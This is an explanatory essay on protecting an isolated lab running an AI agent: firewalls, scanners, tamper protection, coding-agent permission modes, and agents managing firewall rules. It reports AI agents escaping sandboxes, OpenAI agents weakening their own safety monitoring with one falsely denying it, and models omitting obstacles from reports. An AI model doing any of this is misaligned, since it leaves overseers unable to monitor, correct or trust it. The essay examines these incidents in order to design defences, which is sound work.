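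The supply chain is the clearest case in which internal protections don't help. A firewall rule is no use if the machine that applies it is compromised, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that somebody who alters a chip during manufacture can install a hidden way around every other security mechanism. They want buyers to assess suppliers and test a sample of the chips before accepting them, and they want critical parts physically inspected for tampering before first use and periodically afterwards. A small laboratory can do little more than buy from reputable sellers.

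Isolation can fail when agents share hardware. Engadget reports that during OpenAI's tests, agents in separate environments found a way to communicate through the physical processor, even though no network connected them. OpenAI has since added checks for such communication. The laboratory avoids most of this risk because its agent already has its own machine.

OpenAI's stored copy of the web brings outside pages into the isolated room, and some may contain planted instructions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company's guidelines recommend attacking every service a model can reach during training, including the internet cache, to find weaknesses beforehand. The laboratory's package mirror needs the same testing, since the agent reads whatever the mirror holds.

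### The case for switching internal protections off

People who want fewer protections inside an isolated room have some real arguments, the most obvious being speed. Security software noticeably slowed the cheap office computer in AV-Comparatives' test, and large-scale monitoring adds more overhead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A similar overhead would add 20 hours to a project that needs 100 hours on the laboratory's server. Stricter environments also delayed OpenAI's research, and some projects had to wait while engineers moved them to the new systems.

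Upkeep is harder without a network. An administrator who updates the scanner every week takes 52 disks a year into the room for the scanner alone, and any of them could also bring in something unwanted. This is a strong argument against frequent scanner updates, and perhaps against having a scanner on a machine that receives no new files. It applies only weakly to firewall rules and file permissions, which an administrator can write once and leave alone until the work changes.

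Security software also has flaws. A scanner usually has wide access to the computer and opens every file it checks, including files that an attacker has written. A flaw in the scanner could therefore give an attacker's file more access than it would otherwise have. Software that isolates programs has the same problem. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI contributed security fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor and other open-source projects after its tests. The services OpenAI had kept for logging and authentication also turned out to be possible ways out.

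These arguments are most convincing for a single machine that runs fixed software, holds nothing secret from the people in the room and has no AI agent on it. There would be no other machine for an internal firewall to protect and no new files for a scanner to check. If the owner erases the machine after each project, malware can't stay on it. The owner could reasonably leave out both the firewall and the scanner, provided that he doesn't later add a second machine and forget why the first has no protection.

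The laboratory is different because it has several machines, a steady flow of new files and an agent that runs its own commands. The administrator might still decide that the scanner on the model server isn't worth the trouble. It would be much harder for him to justify removing the firewall in front of the agent's machine, since it barely slows anything down and needs no weekly disk.

### What only internal protections can do

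Suppose a disk brings malware onto the researcher's workstation. The air gap stops the malware from contacting its maker, but ransomware can encrypt every file it reaches without further instructions, and the locked door doesn't limit the damage. On an open internal network, the ransomware could encrypt files on every machine in the room. If an internal firewall lets the workstation reach only the file store, and the researcher's account there can change only the current project, the damage is limited to that workstation and that project.

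Isolation can even make malware spread more easily. Administrators tend to postpone updates on disconnected machines and may also relax passwords. If the network has no internal protections either, malware that gets in can exploit old flaws and spread with very little to stop it.

An isolated room also doesn't stop people who are allowed to enter it. To guard against insiders, Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve critical operations on the weights, such as copying them, partly because private companies can't vet their staff as thoroughly as governments can. A second person in the room helps against someone who pockets a disk, but less against someone who runs a script, because a colleague at the next desk can't see what the script is doing. For scripts, access controls have to enforce the two-person rule by refusing the command until a second person has approved it.

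An AI agent, which has legitimate access too, resembles an insider in this respect. The walls do nothing about its mistakes.

Detection also has to happen inside the room, because locking it doesn't show what a program is doing. In September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of the model reaching the internet, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system should then have stopped the run automatically, but Diario TI reports that it didn't and that someone cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

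Those times show that the monitoring worked far better than the response. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The September run continued for about five times that long. Without the monitoring, the run might have continued until somebody happened to read the records, because the perimeter had already failed and nothing else would have drawn attention to it.

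To reduce the delay, OpenAI has since added a control that stops a model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research projects don't each need their own off switch. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide to give the command.

OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Because OpenAI built the system after studying that incident, the result is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one. But it does show that monitoring can give people more than a day to respond before an escape leads to serious harm.

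Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered most dangerous and left out some training and testing in which models used tools. A laboratory that relies on its isolated room may leave similar gaps without thinking about it, by monitoring only the edge firewall.

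An air gap does make detection harder in one way. OpenAI keeps some outside connections partly so that people can monitor its experiments. The laboratory's log collector can't message the administrator's phone while the line is unplugged, so an alert on Friday evening may go unread until Monday. An alarm light above the door would help, but stopping the agent when everyone goes home is cheaper and removes most of the need for an alarm.

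### The arithmetic of two layers

How much removing a layer increases the risk depends on whether the remaining layers fail for the same reasons it does. Suppose an attack has to get past both the room and an internal firewall, and each fails to stop 5% of such attacks. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. Without the firewall, 5% of attacks succeed, which is 20 times as many.

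Real layers seldom fail independently. One administrator may have set up both, with the same password. Both may run on the same hardware, or a visitor may persuade somebody to let him in and connect his laptop behind the firewall. Suppose a shared cause of this kind defeats both layers in 2% of attacks, and the layers fail independently in the other 98%:

- With both layers, the risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 = 0.02245, or about 2.2%.
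- With one layer, it is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069, or 6.9%.

Removing the firewall now multiplies the risk by only about 3. The result depends heavily on how common the shared cause is:

| Attacks in which a shared cause defeats both layers | Risk with both layers | Risk with one layer | Increase | Extra successful attacks per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 5.0% | 20 times | 48 |
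| 0.5% | 0.75% | 5.5% | 7 times | 47 |
| 2% | 2.2% | 6.9% | 3 times | 47 |
| 10% | 10.2% | 14.5% | 1.4 times | 43 |

The last column, which gives the number of extra successful attacks, is a better guide to the effect of removing the firewall than the multiple in the fourth column. As shared causes become more common, the number of extra attacks hardly changes, because the firewall still stops nearly all the attacks that get past the room for unrelated reasons. The multiple shrinks only because the risk was already high with both layers in place, so a smaller multiple doesn't show that the firewall adds little.

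In the same example, with a 2% chance that a shared cause defeats every layer, adding a third layer that also fails 5% of the time would lower the risk only from about 2.2% to 2.0%. Halving the chance of a shared cause would lower it to about 1.2%. Separate passwords for the firewall and the other machines might therefore do more good than another security product. Thiergart and colleagues follow this reasoning when they ask for encryption devices from two manufacturers. The NIST catalogue they build on cautions that more varied equipment is harder to manage and can lead to mistakes.

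All of this assumes that the attack comes from outside and must first get through the room's isolation. An attack can also start inside the room, through an infected disk that somebody has carried in, a dishonest colleague or a misled agent. If no other protection stops these attacks, turning off the internal firewall raises the share that reach the next machine from 5% to 100%, or 950 more per 1,000 attacks.

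## What happens when people turn protections off?

People usually turn a protection off in the middle of a job because it is in the way, and few work out the extra risk first. They often mean to turn it back on afterwards.

### Why people do it

Suppose the endpoint protection on the researcher's workstation quarantines a program she downloaded to convert old data files. She knows where the program came from and thinks it's a false alarm. The administrator could add an exception for that one file, but he is away until Monday and her results are due on Friday. If her account has administrator rights, she can turn the endpoint protection off in less than a minute.

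She may well be right that the alarm is false, since most alarms are when malware is rare. The delay is also certain, while an infection is unlikely and some of the harm would fall on her colleagues. But the only switch she can reach turns off far more protection than the exception would.

*Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 14* (Alyias, Henry and colleagues, 2013) adds that some users think the software slows their computer and some believe they don't need it. The AV-Comparatives test described earlier gives some support to the complaint about speed. Other users want to run a program that the scanner would rightly remove. The threat Microsoft's products detected most often on Windows 8 computers in late 2012 was Keygen, a family of tools that produce licence keys for pirated software.

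AI agents have given people another reason to turn protections off, because they ask for permission so often. An agent that asks before every command needs somebody at the keyboard. For a researcher who wants it to work through the night, the easiest solution is to turn the requests off.

### When security software does the damage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its endpoint protection software, and crashed millions of Windows computers. Part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel so that it can monitor other programs, and an error there can stop the whole machine. The update, a small file of detection rules, crashed Windows by making Falcon try to read a 21st value from a list of 20. Many computers crashed again every time they restarted.

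CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had failed by then. They made up less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Computers that kept crashing often couldn't receive the fix, so staff had to delete the file by hand from each machine. CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of its Windows installations were working again by 25 July. Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in computer outages, estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

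If a company had turned off CrowdStrike's Falcon the day before the July 2024 outage, its computers would not have crashed. Users who say that security software can do more harm than malware can therefore cite at least one very expensive example.

The example supports updating carefully more than it supports having no protection. CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once. They could already delay new versions of the Falcon program, but that setting didn't cover files of detection rules. CrowdStrike has since started releasing such files in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive. An administrator can now update one machine, wait a few hours and then update the rest. The other machines go without the newest rules for those hours, which is a much smaller loss than going without a scanner.

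### Infection rates with and without protection

Alyias and colleagues measured what happens on computers that lack protection, using reports from Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool. Most computers in the sample received the tool automatically each month. It searches for certain common malware and removes what it finds. If the computer's administrator has agreed, it also reports the result and the state of the antivirus software to Microsoft.

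In the second half of 2012, about 24% of the computers scanned each month had no real-time protection or an out-of-date version. Each month, the scans removed infections from 11.6 to 13.6 of every 1,000 of these computers, compared with 1.4 to 3.8 of every 1,000 protected ones. On average, the unprotected computers were 5.5 times as likely to be found infected.

This is an association, and the report itself contains two reasons to doubt that missing protection caused all of it. Some malware turns security software off, so the infection may have come first. Users who turn protection off to run pirated software also take more risks than other people, and might have had more infections anyway. Alyias and colleagues still say that installing and using security software can reduce infections by more than 80%. That figure appears to come from the same ratio (1 − 1/5.5 = 82%), which would attribute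 the whole difference to the software.

Whether protection was turned off before or after the malware arrived could matter a great deal. Suppose 24,000 of 100,000 computers are unprotected, and the tool finds malware on 12.5 of every 1,000 unprotected computers. That makes 300 infected computers without protection and, if the infection rate is 5.5 times as high without protection as with it, about 173 infected computers with protection. Now suppose malware had turned off the protection on 100 of the 300. Those 100 were protected when the malware arrived, so they should be counted with the protected computers, and the ratio of the infection rates falls from 5.5 to 2.3. If the number was 150, the ratio falls to 1.5. The report doesn't estimate how often malware turned off the protection.

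A later comparison that includes expired security software is less open to this objection, because subscriptions usually expire when nobody pays for them, which has little to do with malware. According to SC Magazine's *Microsoft report explores dangers of running expired security software*, Microsoft found infections on 0.6% of computers with up-to-date protection, 2.2% of those with expired protection and 2.4% of those with none. The data cover Windows 8 and 8.1 computers outside company networks. Microsoft's *Your Antivirus protection has expired. So what?* dates the data to the first half of 2014 and says that 9.3% of these computers had expired software. But people who ignore renewal notices may ignore other warnings too, so this comparison doesn't prove that the lack of current protection caused the extra infections either.

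In the laboratory tests described earlier, antivirus products stopped nearly all the malware, so turning off a working scanner raises the risk from malware that reaches the computer. How much it raises a particular user's risk depends on how much malware reaches their computer and whether the scanner would have recognised it.

Those conditions vary widely. In Georgia, unprotected computers were 14 times as likely to be infected as protected ones. In South Korea they were only 1.6 times as likely, because two malware families had spread through both groups in similar proportions. In Pakistan, the tool found malware on more than one in ten unprotected computers in five of the six months.

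All these figures are more than ten years old, and Windows now comes with its own antivirus software, but the figures still help explain why people keep turning protection off. Even if antivirus software accounted for the whole difference in infection rates in 2012, it prevented only about ten infections a month per 1,000 computers. A user who went without it for a month had about a 99% chance of avoiding infection, and would probably have concluded that the scanner did nothing.

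### What investigators find after a break-in

Newsline's *Cybercriminals Disabled or Wiped-Out Logs in 82% of Attacks with Missing Telemetry*, which reprints an announcement by the security company Sophos, covers computer break-ins that Sophos analysed from January 2022 to the middle of 2023. Activity records were missing in nearly 42% of the cases. In 82% of the cases with missing records, the attackers had turned off the recording or erased the records, which is about a third of all the cases (0.42 × 0.82 = 34%).

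These figures are about records, so they don't measure how often a scanner or firewall was off. They also aren't evidence that missing records lead to break-ins, since the attackers usually removed the records after getting in. Missing records do slow the investigation and make it harder to find out what the attackers took.

The sample also leaves out attacks that failed, because an organisation whose protections worked has little reason to call Sophos. Comparisons between years are risky too, because a percentage can change when the company offers a new service, even if attackers behave as before. Sophos (2026) analysed 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, but the company had begun to let customers hire its investigators by the hour, and most of these smaller jobs involved compromised Microsoft 365 accounts.

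An administrator who finds a protection turned off has to work out whether a colleague or an attacker did it. Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection* says that attempts to change security settings typically indicate a larger attack, and Microsoft's business products raise an alert when they detect such an attempt. In an office where people turn the scanner off every week to save time, an administrator may assume that a colleague set off the alert.

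### Taking the decision away from the user

Tamper protection stops programs, and often local users, from switching off endpoint protection. Microsoft's version keeps real-time scanning, behaviour monitoring, cloud checks and signature updates on. A blocked change may appear to succeed, so an administrator who sees no error message can't assume the setting has changed.

According to Microsoft's *Prevent changes to security settings with Tamper Protection*, the feature is on by default on a home computer and stops other apps from changing the protected settings, but a person with administrator rights can still change them in the Windows Security app. The researcher could therefore turn her scanner off if she manages her own workstation.

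In an organisation that uses Microsoft's business product, the security team makes this decision from a central service. Changes that a local administrator makes to the protected settings have no effect, and neither do changes made through Group Policy, an older tool for managing many Windows computers at once.

A local administrator on a centrally managed computer can still change more than this suggests:

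| Setting | Home computer | Centrally managed computer |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time scanning | Can turn it off in the Windows Security app | Cannot turn it off while tamper protection is on |
| Tamper protection | Can turn it off in the same app | Cannot normally turn it off |
| Files and folders the scanner skips | Can add more | Can add more, unless the organisation has locked the list |
| Firewall rules | Can add more | Can add more, unless the organisation has blocked local rules |

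The third row is easy to overlook. *Configure local administrator merge behavior for lists*, a copy of Microsoft's description of the setting, explains that Windows combines the local administrator's list of exceptions with the central one by default. An organisation can turn this off, and tamper protection can then lock the list. But Microsoft says the lock doesn't work on computers managed jointly by Intune and Configuration Manager, two Microsoft tools. On a computer without the lock, a local administrator who can't turn the scanner off could tell it to skip most of the disk, which would have nearly the same effect.

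Similarly, Windows merges local firewall rules with central ones unless the organisation prevents it, according to Microsoft's older guide *Adding the Setting that Prevents Local Administrators from Applying Conflicting Rules*. Microsoft also warns that on a Mac without the recommended central management, a local administrator can remove the scanner's full disk access.

Microsoft also provides a temporary way around tamper protection, called troubleshooting mode. A member of the security team can put a computer into this mode to find out whether the antivirus software is blocking a program or slowing the machine. The local administrator can then change most settings, and can even turn tamper protection off, but can't turn off or uninstall the antivirus software itself. The mode ends after four hours and the earlier settings return. The system records the settings before and after, and each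 computer can spend at most eight hours a day in this mode.

This would solve the researcher's problem on Friday if somebody on the security team answered her message. The command can take up to 15 minutes to reach her computer. But it comes from an online service, so a computer in the locked room couldn't receive it while the outside line was unplugged.

Central management also lets anyone with the right account turn tamper protection off for the whole organisation, so a stolen password for that account could do more damage than any one careless user. For a laboratory of a few people, the main benefit would be that the researcher has to ask the administrator before turning anything off, though the administrator could still do so without asking anyone.

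### Coding agents and their permission modes

Coding agents come with their own protections, which users can usually turn off. Products differ in what they restrict by default. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default. OpenAI's Codex came with one switched on in 2025. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025, but users of the command-line version had to turn it on themselves. The version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers puts every session in a sandbox.

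Separately from the sandbox, Claude Code has permission modes, which determine who approves an action before the agent carries it out. The table compares the main choices, using Anthropic's descriptions.

| Setting | Who or what decides | What Anthropic says about it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user, before each file change and almost every command | Safe in principle, but users stop paying attention |
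| Sandbox | Fixed limits on folders and websites; the user decides about anything outside them | Safe, but needs upkeep, and some tasks don't work inside it |
| Auto mode | A classifier, which blocks actions it considers dangerous | Reduces risk without eliminating it |
| Bypassing permissions | Nobody | "unsafe in most situations" |

The warning in the last row comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The command that bypasses permission checks has the word "dangerously" in its name, but 25% of interactive sessions still start with those checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

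Manual approval was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing it with auto mode on its plans for individuals and small teams. Business customers using Claude through the Enterprise plan or a cloud provider still had to turn on auto mode themselves, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

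A test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much the protections help. The testers ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Against the model GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded in Auto-review mode and 19.03% succeeded in Full Access mode, which removes restrictions. The model and the attacks were the same in both modes, so the change of mode very probably caused the difference. The infection statistics don't support such a strong conclusion about cause.

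Against three Claude models, no prompt injection attack succeeded in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded with permissions bypassed. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves, so the test could show little about what auto mode added. The comparison between companies is weaker evidence, because Anthropic paid for it and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards. Prompt injection is also not the only danger, since an agent with permissions bypassed can still delete the wrong folder.

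### How much does a user's approval protect?

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. An earlier post reported 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were for harmless commands.

Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task with an AI agent. During each task, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

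These testers worked in a test environment, so they had less at stake than the laboratory's researcher would, and they might have been more careful with their own files. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to change the default. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

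In this experiment, having a person check every command as well as the classifier would have added very little protection. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 instead of 937, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%. The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only about 5% of the 116 that the classifier missed, which suggests that the two tend to fail together, like the locked room and the firewall in the earlier example.

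The classifier is also less reliable than the 89% may suggest. Before the launch, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

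A sandbox reduces the number of permission decisions instead of passing them to a classifier. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the company's sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. If the agent would otherwise ask 100 times during a task, the researcher would get 16 requests. That is well below the 50 requests after which the testers did worst, but even early in a session the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

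The larger benefit is that the sandbox still applies when she approves the wrong thing inside it. A command that tries to send her notes to an unlisted website fails, or at least produces a new request that names the site. Anthropic overstates this when it says that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated", because the agent can still damage the files in its project folder. The 84% figure measures only how often people were interrupted, and it comes from the staff of an AI company, who may use the agent differently from other people.

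Users do seem to consider larger decisions more carefully. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, they reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about style or cost rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. The researcher's approval is more useful if the agent asks for it rarely, about something she understands, but it offers very little protection if nothing else can stop a dangerous command from reaching the file store.

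### What happens afterwards

A short interruption in protection can become a long one simply because somebody forgets to end it. Microsoft's *Latest Security Intelligence Report Shows 24 Percent of PCs are Unprotected* noted in 2013 that some people pause their antivirus software and forget to turn it back on. OnMSFT's *Over half of Windows 7 machines don't run any AV software* reports that in early 2017, most unprotected Windows 8 computers had antivirus software that was turned off, and a significant share of Windows 10 users had "snoozed" theirs. Malware had turned off some of this software, so forgetfulness doesn't explain every case.

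Forgetting once to turn a protection back on can leave it off for longer than all the deliberate interruptions combined. Suppose the researcher turns her scanner off for 20 minutes every week to run the converter, which adds up to about 17 hours a year. If she forgets to turn it back on once and notices a month later, she adds another 720 hours, or about 98% of the year's total. An automatic reset after four hours, like the one in Microsoft's troubleshooting mode, would cut that lapse to four hours.

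Exceptions last even longer, because nothing looks wrong while they are in force. By June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code on the command line had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially the same as allowing everything. A user might add such a rule for one afternoon's work, and it will still apply to what the agent does next month.

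Auto mode ignores these very broad rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Auto mode is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending private code to an outside address, so a user who wants Claude to carry one out has to leave auto mode first. She may intend to make a single exception but also bring back a rule she wrote months ago and has forgotten.

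The same thing can happen with the scanner. Suppose the administrator comes back on Monday and sets the scanner to skip the researcher's whole downloads folder so that the converter will run. The researcher needs the converter for only a week, but a year later the exception is still in place, and the scanner reports no malware in that folder because it never checks it.

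## Should an AI agent be able to turn off its own protections?

The researcher who switched off her scanner knew where the blocked program came from, and she could weigh her deadline against the risk. An agent running under her account has the same permissions and can run into the same block, but it is in a worse position to decide what to do about it.

### How an agent's position differs from a user's

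An agent's next action can depend on text that a stranger wrote. If the researcher reads on a website that she should turn off her antivirus software before installing something, she can consider who wrote that and what they stand to gain. A model may do the same, but not every time. An attacker can plant the advice in many places and succeed if a model follows it even once.

The agent also has a task to finish, and a blocked connection can look much like a missing file or a typing mistake. Agents are useful for long jobs because they try other ways round such errors. OpenAI now describes its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are insufficient. The researcher also wants to finish her work, but she cares about her colleagues' files and can decide to leave the job until Monday.

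An AI agent can spread a bad decision faster and more widely than a person can. A user needs most of a minute to turn off one scanner, while an agent with the right credentials could change fifty machines in that time. A large organisation may also run hundreds of copies of the same agent, all likely to misread the same situation in the same way.

An agent may also take an instruction about one thing as permission for another. Suppose the researcher asks it to remove whatever is slowing down her tests. A new colleague would understand that she means her own code, even if the administrator's logging program is slowing the tests too. The agent might think the instruction covers the logging program as well, in which case it would have little reason to ask before removing it.

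In a few respects, an agent is better suited than a person to turn off its protections. It doesn't get bored by the fiftieth request, and it can restore a setting on schedule when a busy person would forget.

### The October 2026 disclosure

OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during coding work and that one of them then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Zorz reports that the reason is still unknown (*OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026).

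The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI is considering two explanations, overzealous instruction-following and a particular tendency to evade monitoring. Some evidence supports the first. ABC News reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. But an agent inclined to evade monitoring might also look for an instruction that seemed to allow it.

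The false denial fits evasion better, but it isn't strong evidence, because models also leave things out of reports unrelated to monitoring. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that two newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

A matched test could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could give agents loosely worded tasks in which the instruction might cover either a monitor or an unrelated component that is equally in the way. Agents that are merely too literal should remove both about equally often, while agents that tend to evade monitoring should remove the monitor more often. OpenAI is developing evaluations for this tendency.

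The laboratory's administrator can take away the agents' permission to change the monitoring without waiting for the results, because this helps whether the agents were too literal or were evading. Clearer instructions would help a good deal in the first case, but perhaps very little in the second.

### The case for letting agents change settings

Errors in firewall settings are common even when no agent is involved, and *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) notes that they often occur with large, complex rule sets and unclear user interfaces. Most large companies also need more than one make of firewall, so their administrators have to write the same policy in several forms. An agent could check every rule each night and find any temporary rule that somebody left at the top of the list.

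An agent could also respond much faster than a person. If ransomware starts encrypting the file store at three in the morning, an agent could cut off the infected workstation in seconds, while the administrator would only discover the damage when he came in. An agent that can fix small problems itself also asks fewer questions, so people are more likely to read the ones it does ask.

These are good arguments for letting an agent manage a firewall, but it need not be the agent that the firewall confines. The laboratory could give the job to a separate agent that reads only rules and connection records, not the researcher's downloads. That agent would see much less hostile text and would have no task that the firewall obstructs. The separation is incomplete if both agents run on the same model, since they may make the same mistakes. It fails if the working agent can send instructions to the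 one that manages the firewall.

### How often automated changes are wrong

The best recent figures come from laboratory tests. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026) tested how well models turn help-desk requests into network access rules. They wrote 450 requests for an invented university network and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the intended rule exactly. Of the 17 models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best, getting 3.1% of requests wrong in a small network. The weakest model got 75.8% wrong.

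Vague requests caused most of the errors. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when requests identified every user and service by number, but it got 5.3% of requests wrong when the user only implied what was needed, for example by complaining that a service wasn't working. In larger networks, showing the models only the relevant part of the network lowered the best error rate to 1.3%.

Some of the errors would be hard to notice. Wessner and colleagues did 100 runs of one request, in which a laboratory technician wanted to move programs from his PC to a server. In 60 of the runs, GPT-4.1 named the right person and server but left out the restriction to his own PC, so he could have connected from any device. Everything he needed would have worked, so he would have had no reason to report a fault. The result also suggests that copies of one agent could repeat the same mistake across a network.

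A second model could check each new rule against the existing ones, but *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) found that models do this badly. When asked whether a proposed change conflicted with a security rule already in force, the models tested missed between 32% and 58% of the conflicts, depending on the model and the method. The paper's summary gives a narrower range of 35% to 48%. The table compares some of these models with a random forest, an older kind of classifier trained on labelled examples.

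| Checker | Conflicts missed | Harmless changes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, with instructions only | 32% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini, with relevant examples | 58% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1, trained further for the task | 57% | 5% |
| Random forest | 6% | 16% |

The models often failed because they lacked information about which machines belonged to which group. For example, a request to give one computer access conflicts with a rule blocking the student dormitories only if that computer is in a dormitory. A model that can't look this up tends to treat the request as compatible with the rule. Zhang and colleagues built a system that makes the model look up such facts in a live record of the network before it decides. They report that this reduced the share of missed conflicts by more than 30 percentage points on their own test collection. The random forest doesn't need these lookups, but they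 found that it performs much worse when people use new wording or the network offers new services.

Suppose agents make 1,000 rule changes a day at GPT-4.1's error rate of 3.1%, and every wrong rule conflicts with an existing one. The GPT-4.1 checker would let through about 18 of the 31 wrong rules and flag about 48 correct changes. The random forest would let through about two wrong rules and flag about 155 correct changes, which would take someone a day to review. The laboratory may need only one change a week, so the same error rate would give it about three wrong rules in two years, before any checking.

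These estimates combine two studies that used different tasks and invented networks. The models tested are well behind today's best, which would probably do better. Neither study measured errors on a firewall in daily use.

### Letting the agent tighten but not loosen

An administrator can let an agent remove permissions but never add them, as Linux does with a program that restricts itself. The agent could then cut off an infected workstation at night but couldn't open a route to the internet.

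Software has to enforce this by checking that every connection the firewall permits after the change was also permitted before it. The check is simple for a plain allowlist, where deleting an entry can only tighten the policy. It is harder for a list that mixes permissions and blocks, because deleting a blocking rule, or moving it below a permission, loosens the policy even though the agent has added nothing.

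Some changes pass this check and still weaken the protection. If the agent deletes rule 3, which lets its machine send records to the log collector, the firewall permits fewer connections, but the administrator can no longer see what the agent is doing. The agent could also block the scanner's updates or the connection somebody would use to stop the agent. The administrator therefore needs a list of connections that the agent may not block.

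Blocking too much also does harm. An attacker who can't get data out might still plant text that persuades the agent to block access to the file store the day before a deadline. Wrong blocks accumulate because the agent can't undo them. If it adds 20 blocks a day and 3% are wrong, 18 wrong blocks will be in force after a month, and somebody will be tempted to delete every block, including the correct ones. Blocks that expire after a few hours avoid most of these problems, as long as the firewall then returns to rules that a person approved.

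The main drawback of an agent that can only tighten rules is that it can't fix a rule that is too strict. Those are the rules people complain about, so the agent will do little to reduce the administrator's queue of requests.

### Letting the agent propose a change

In Wessner and colleagues' design, the model never applies rule changes itself. When a user writes, for example, that she needs to do experiments with the robot arm, the model turns this into a structured request that names the user, the service and the port. Ordinary software works out which rules would have to change, then requires approval from both the people responsible for the user's department and those responsible for the robot arm. If the model gets the request wrong and everybody approves it, the error can affect at most two sets of rules.

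*Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* proposes a similar division. The model fills in a fixed form, and separate software translates the form into the firewall's language and verifies the result. A filter can reject dangerous proposals, such as a rule that lets every machine connect to every other, before a person sees them.

Automatic checks also reduce how much a human has to review. *RuleForge* (2026) describes a system that writes rules for detecting attacks on websites. Each rule has to pass artificial tests, then a model's assessment, then a trial against real traffic before it reaches a human reviewer. The paper warns that the model's assessment may be too generous because models of the same family write and assess the rules.

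Reviewers can be good at spotting visible errors. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), security experts examined model-written rules for detecting intrusions. In one simple scenario, they marked 70% of the rules as flawed or in need of changes, and they were more confident than in the harder scenarios. One expert noticed that a rule used port 22 for a program that runs on port 2222. But these experts were looking for flaws, while an administrator may approve rules between other jobs. A missing limit, like the one in the technician's rule, is also harder to spot than a wrong number, because everything on the screen is correct.

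Wessner and colleagues point out that an attacker who alters the records of users and services could mislead both the model and the person reviewing its work. They argue that help-desk staff already face this danger. They leave open whether their design makes reviewers more or less careful.

This arrangement causes delays. An agent that needs a rule at ten in the evening gets it the next morning, and should do other work in the meantime instead of looking for a way around the restriction. The arrangement also gives no protection if the agent can approve its own proposals, perhaps because it runs under the administrator's account, or if it can edit a proposal after the administrator has approved it.

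### Letting the agent experiment in a copy

The administrator can let the agent freely change a copy of the firewall's rules, since the copy doesn't protect anything. He puts the copy in a virtual machine with stand-ins for the package mirror, the model server and the log collector. When the agent has a version that works, software lists the differences from the original. The administrator decides which to apply to the real firewall and deletes the copy. Docker's sandboxes give an agent similar freedom.

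Building such a copy might take a day for a laboratory with six machines. A large company would struggle to copy its whole network, and would have to update the copy whenever the original changed. A rule that works in the copy can still interrupt a service that the copy didn't include.

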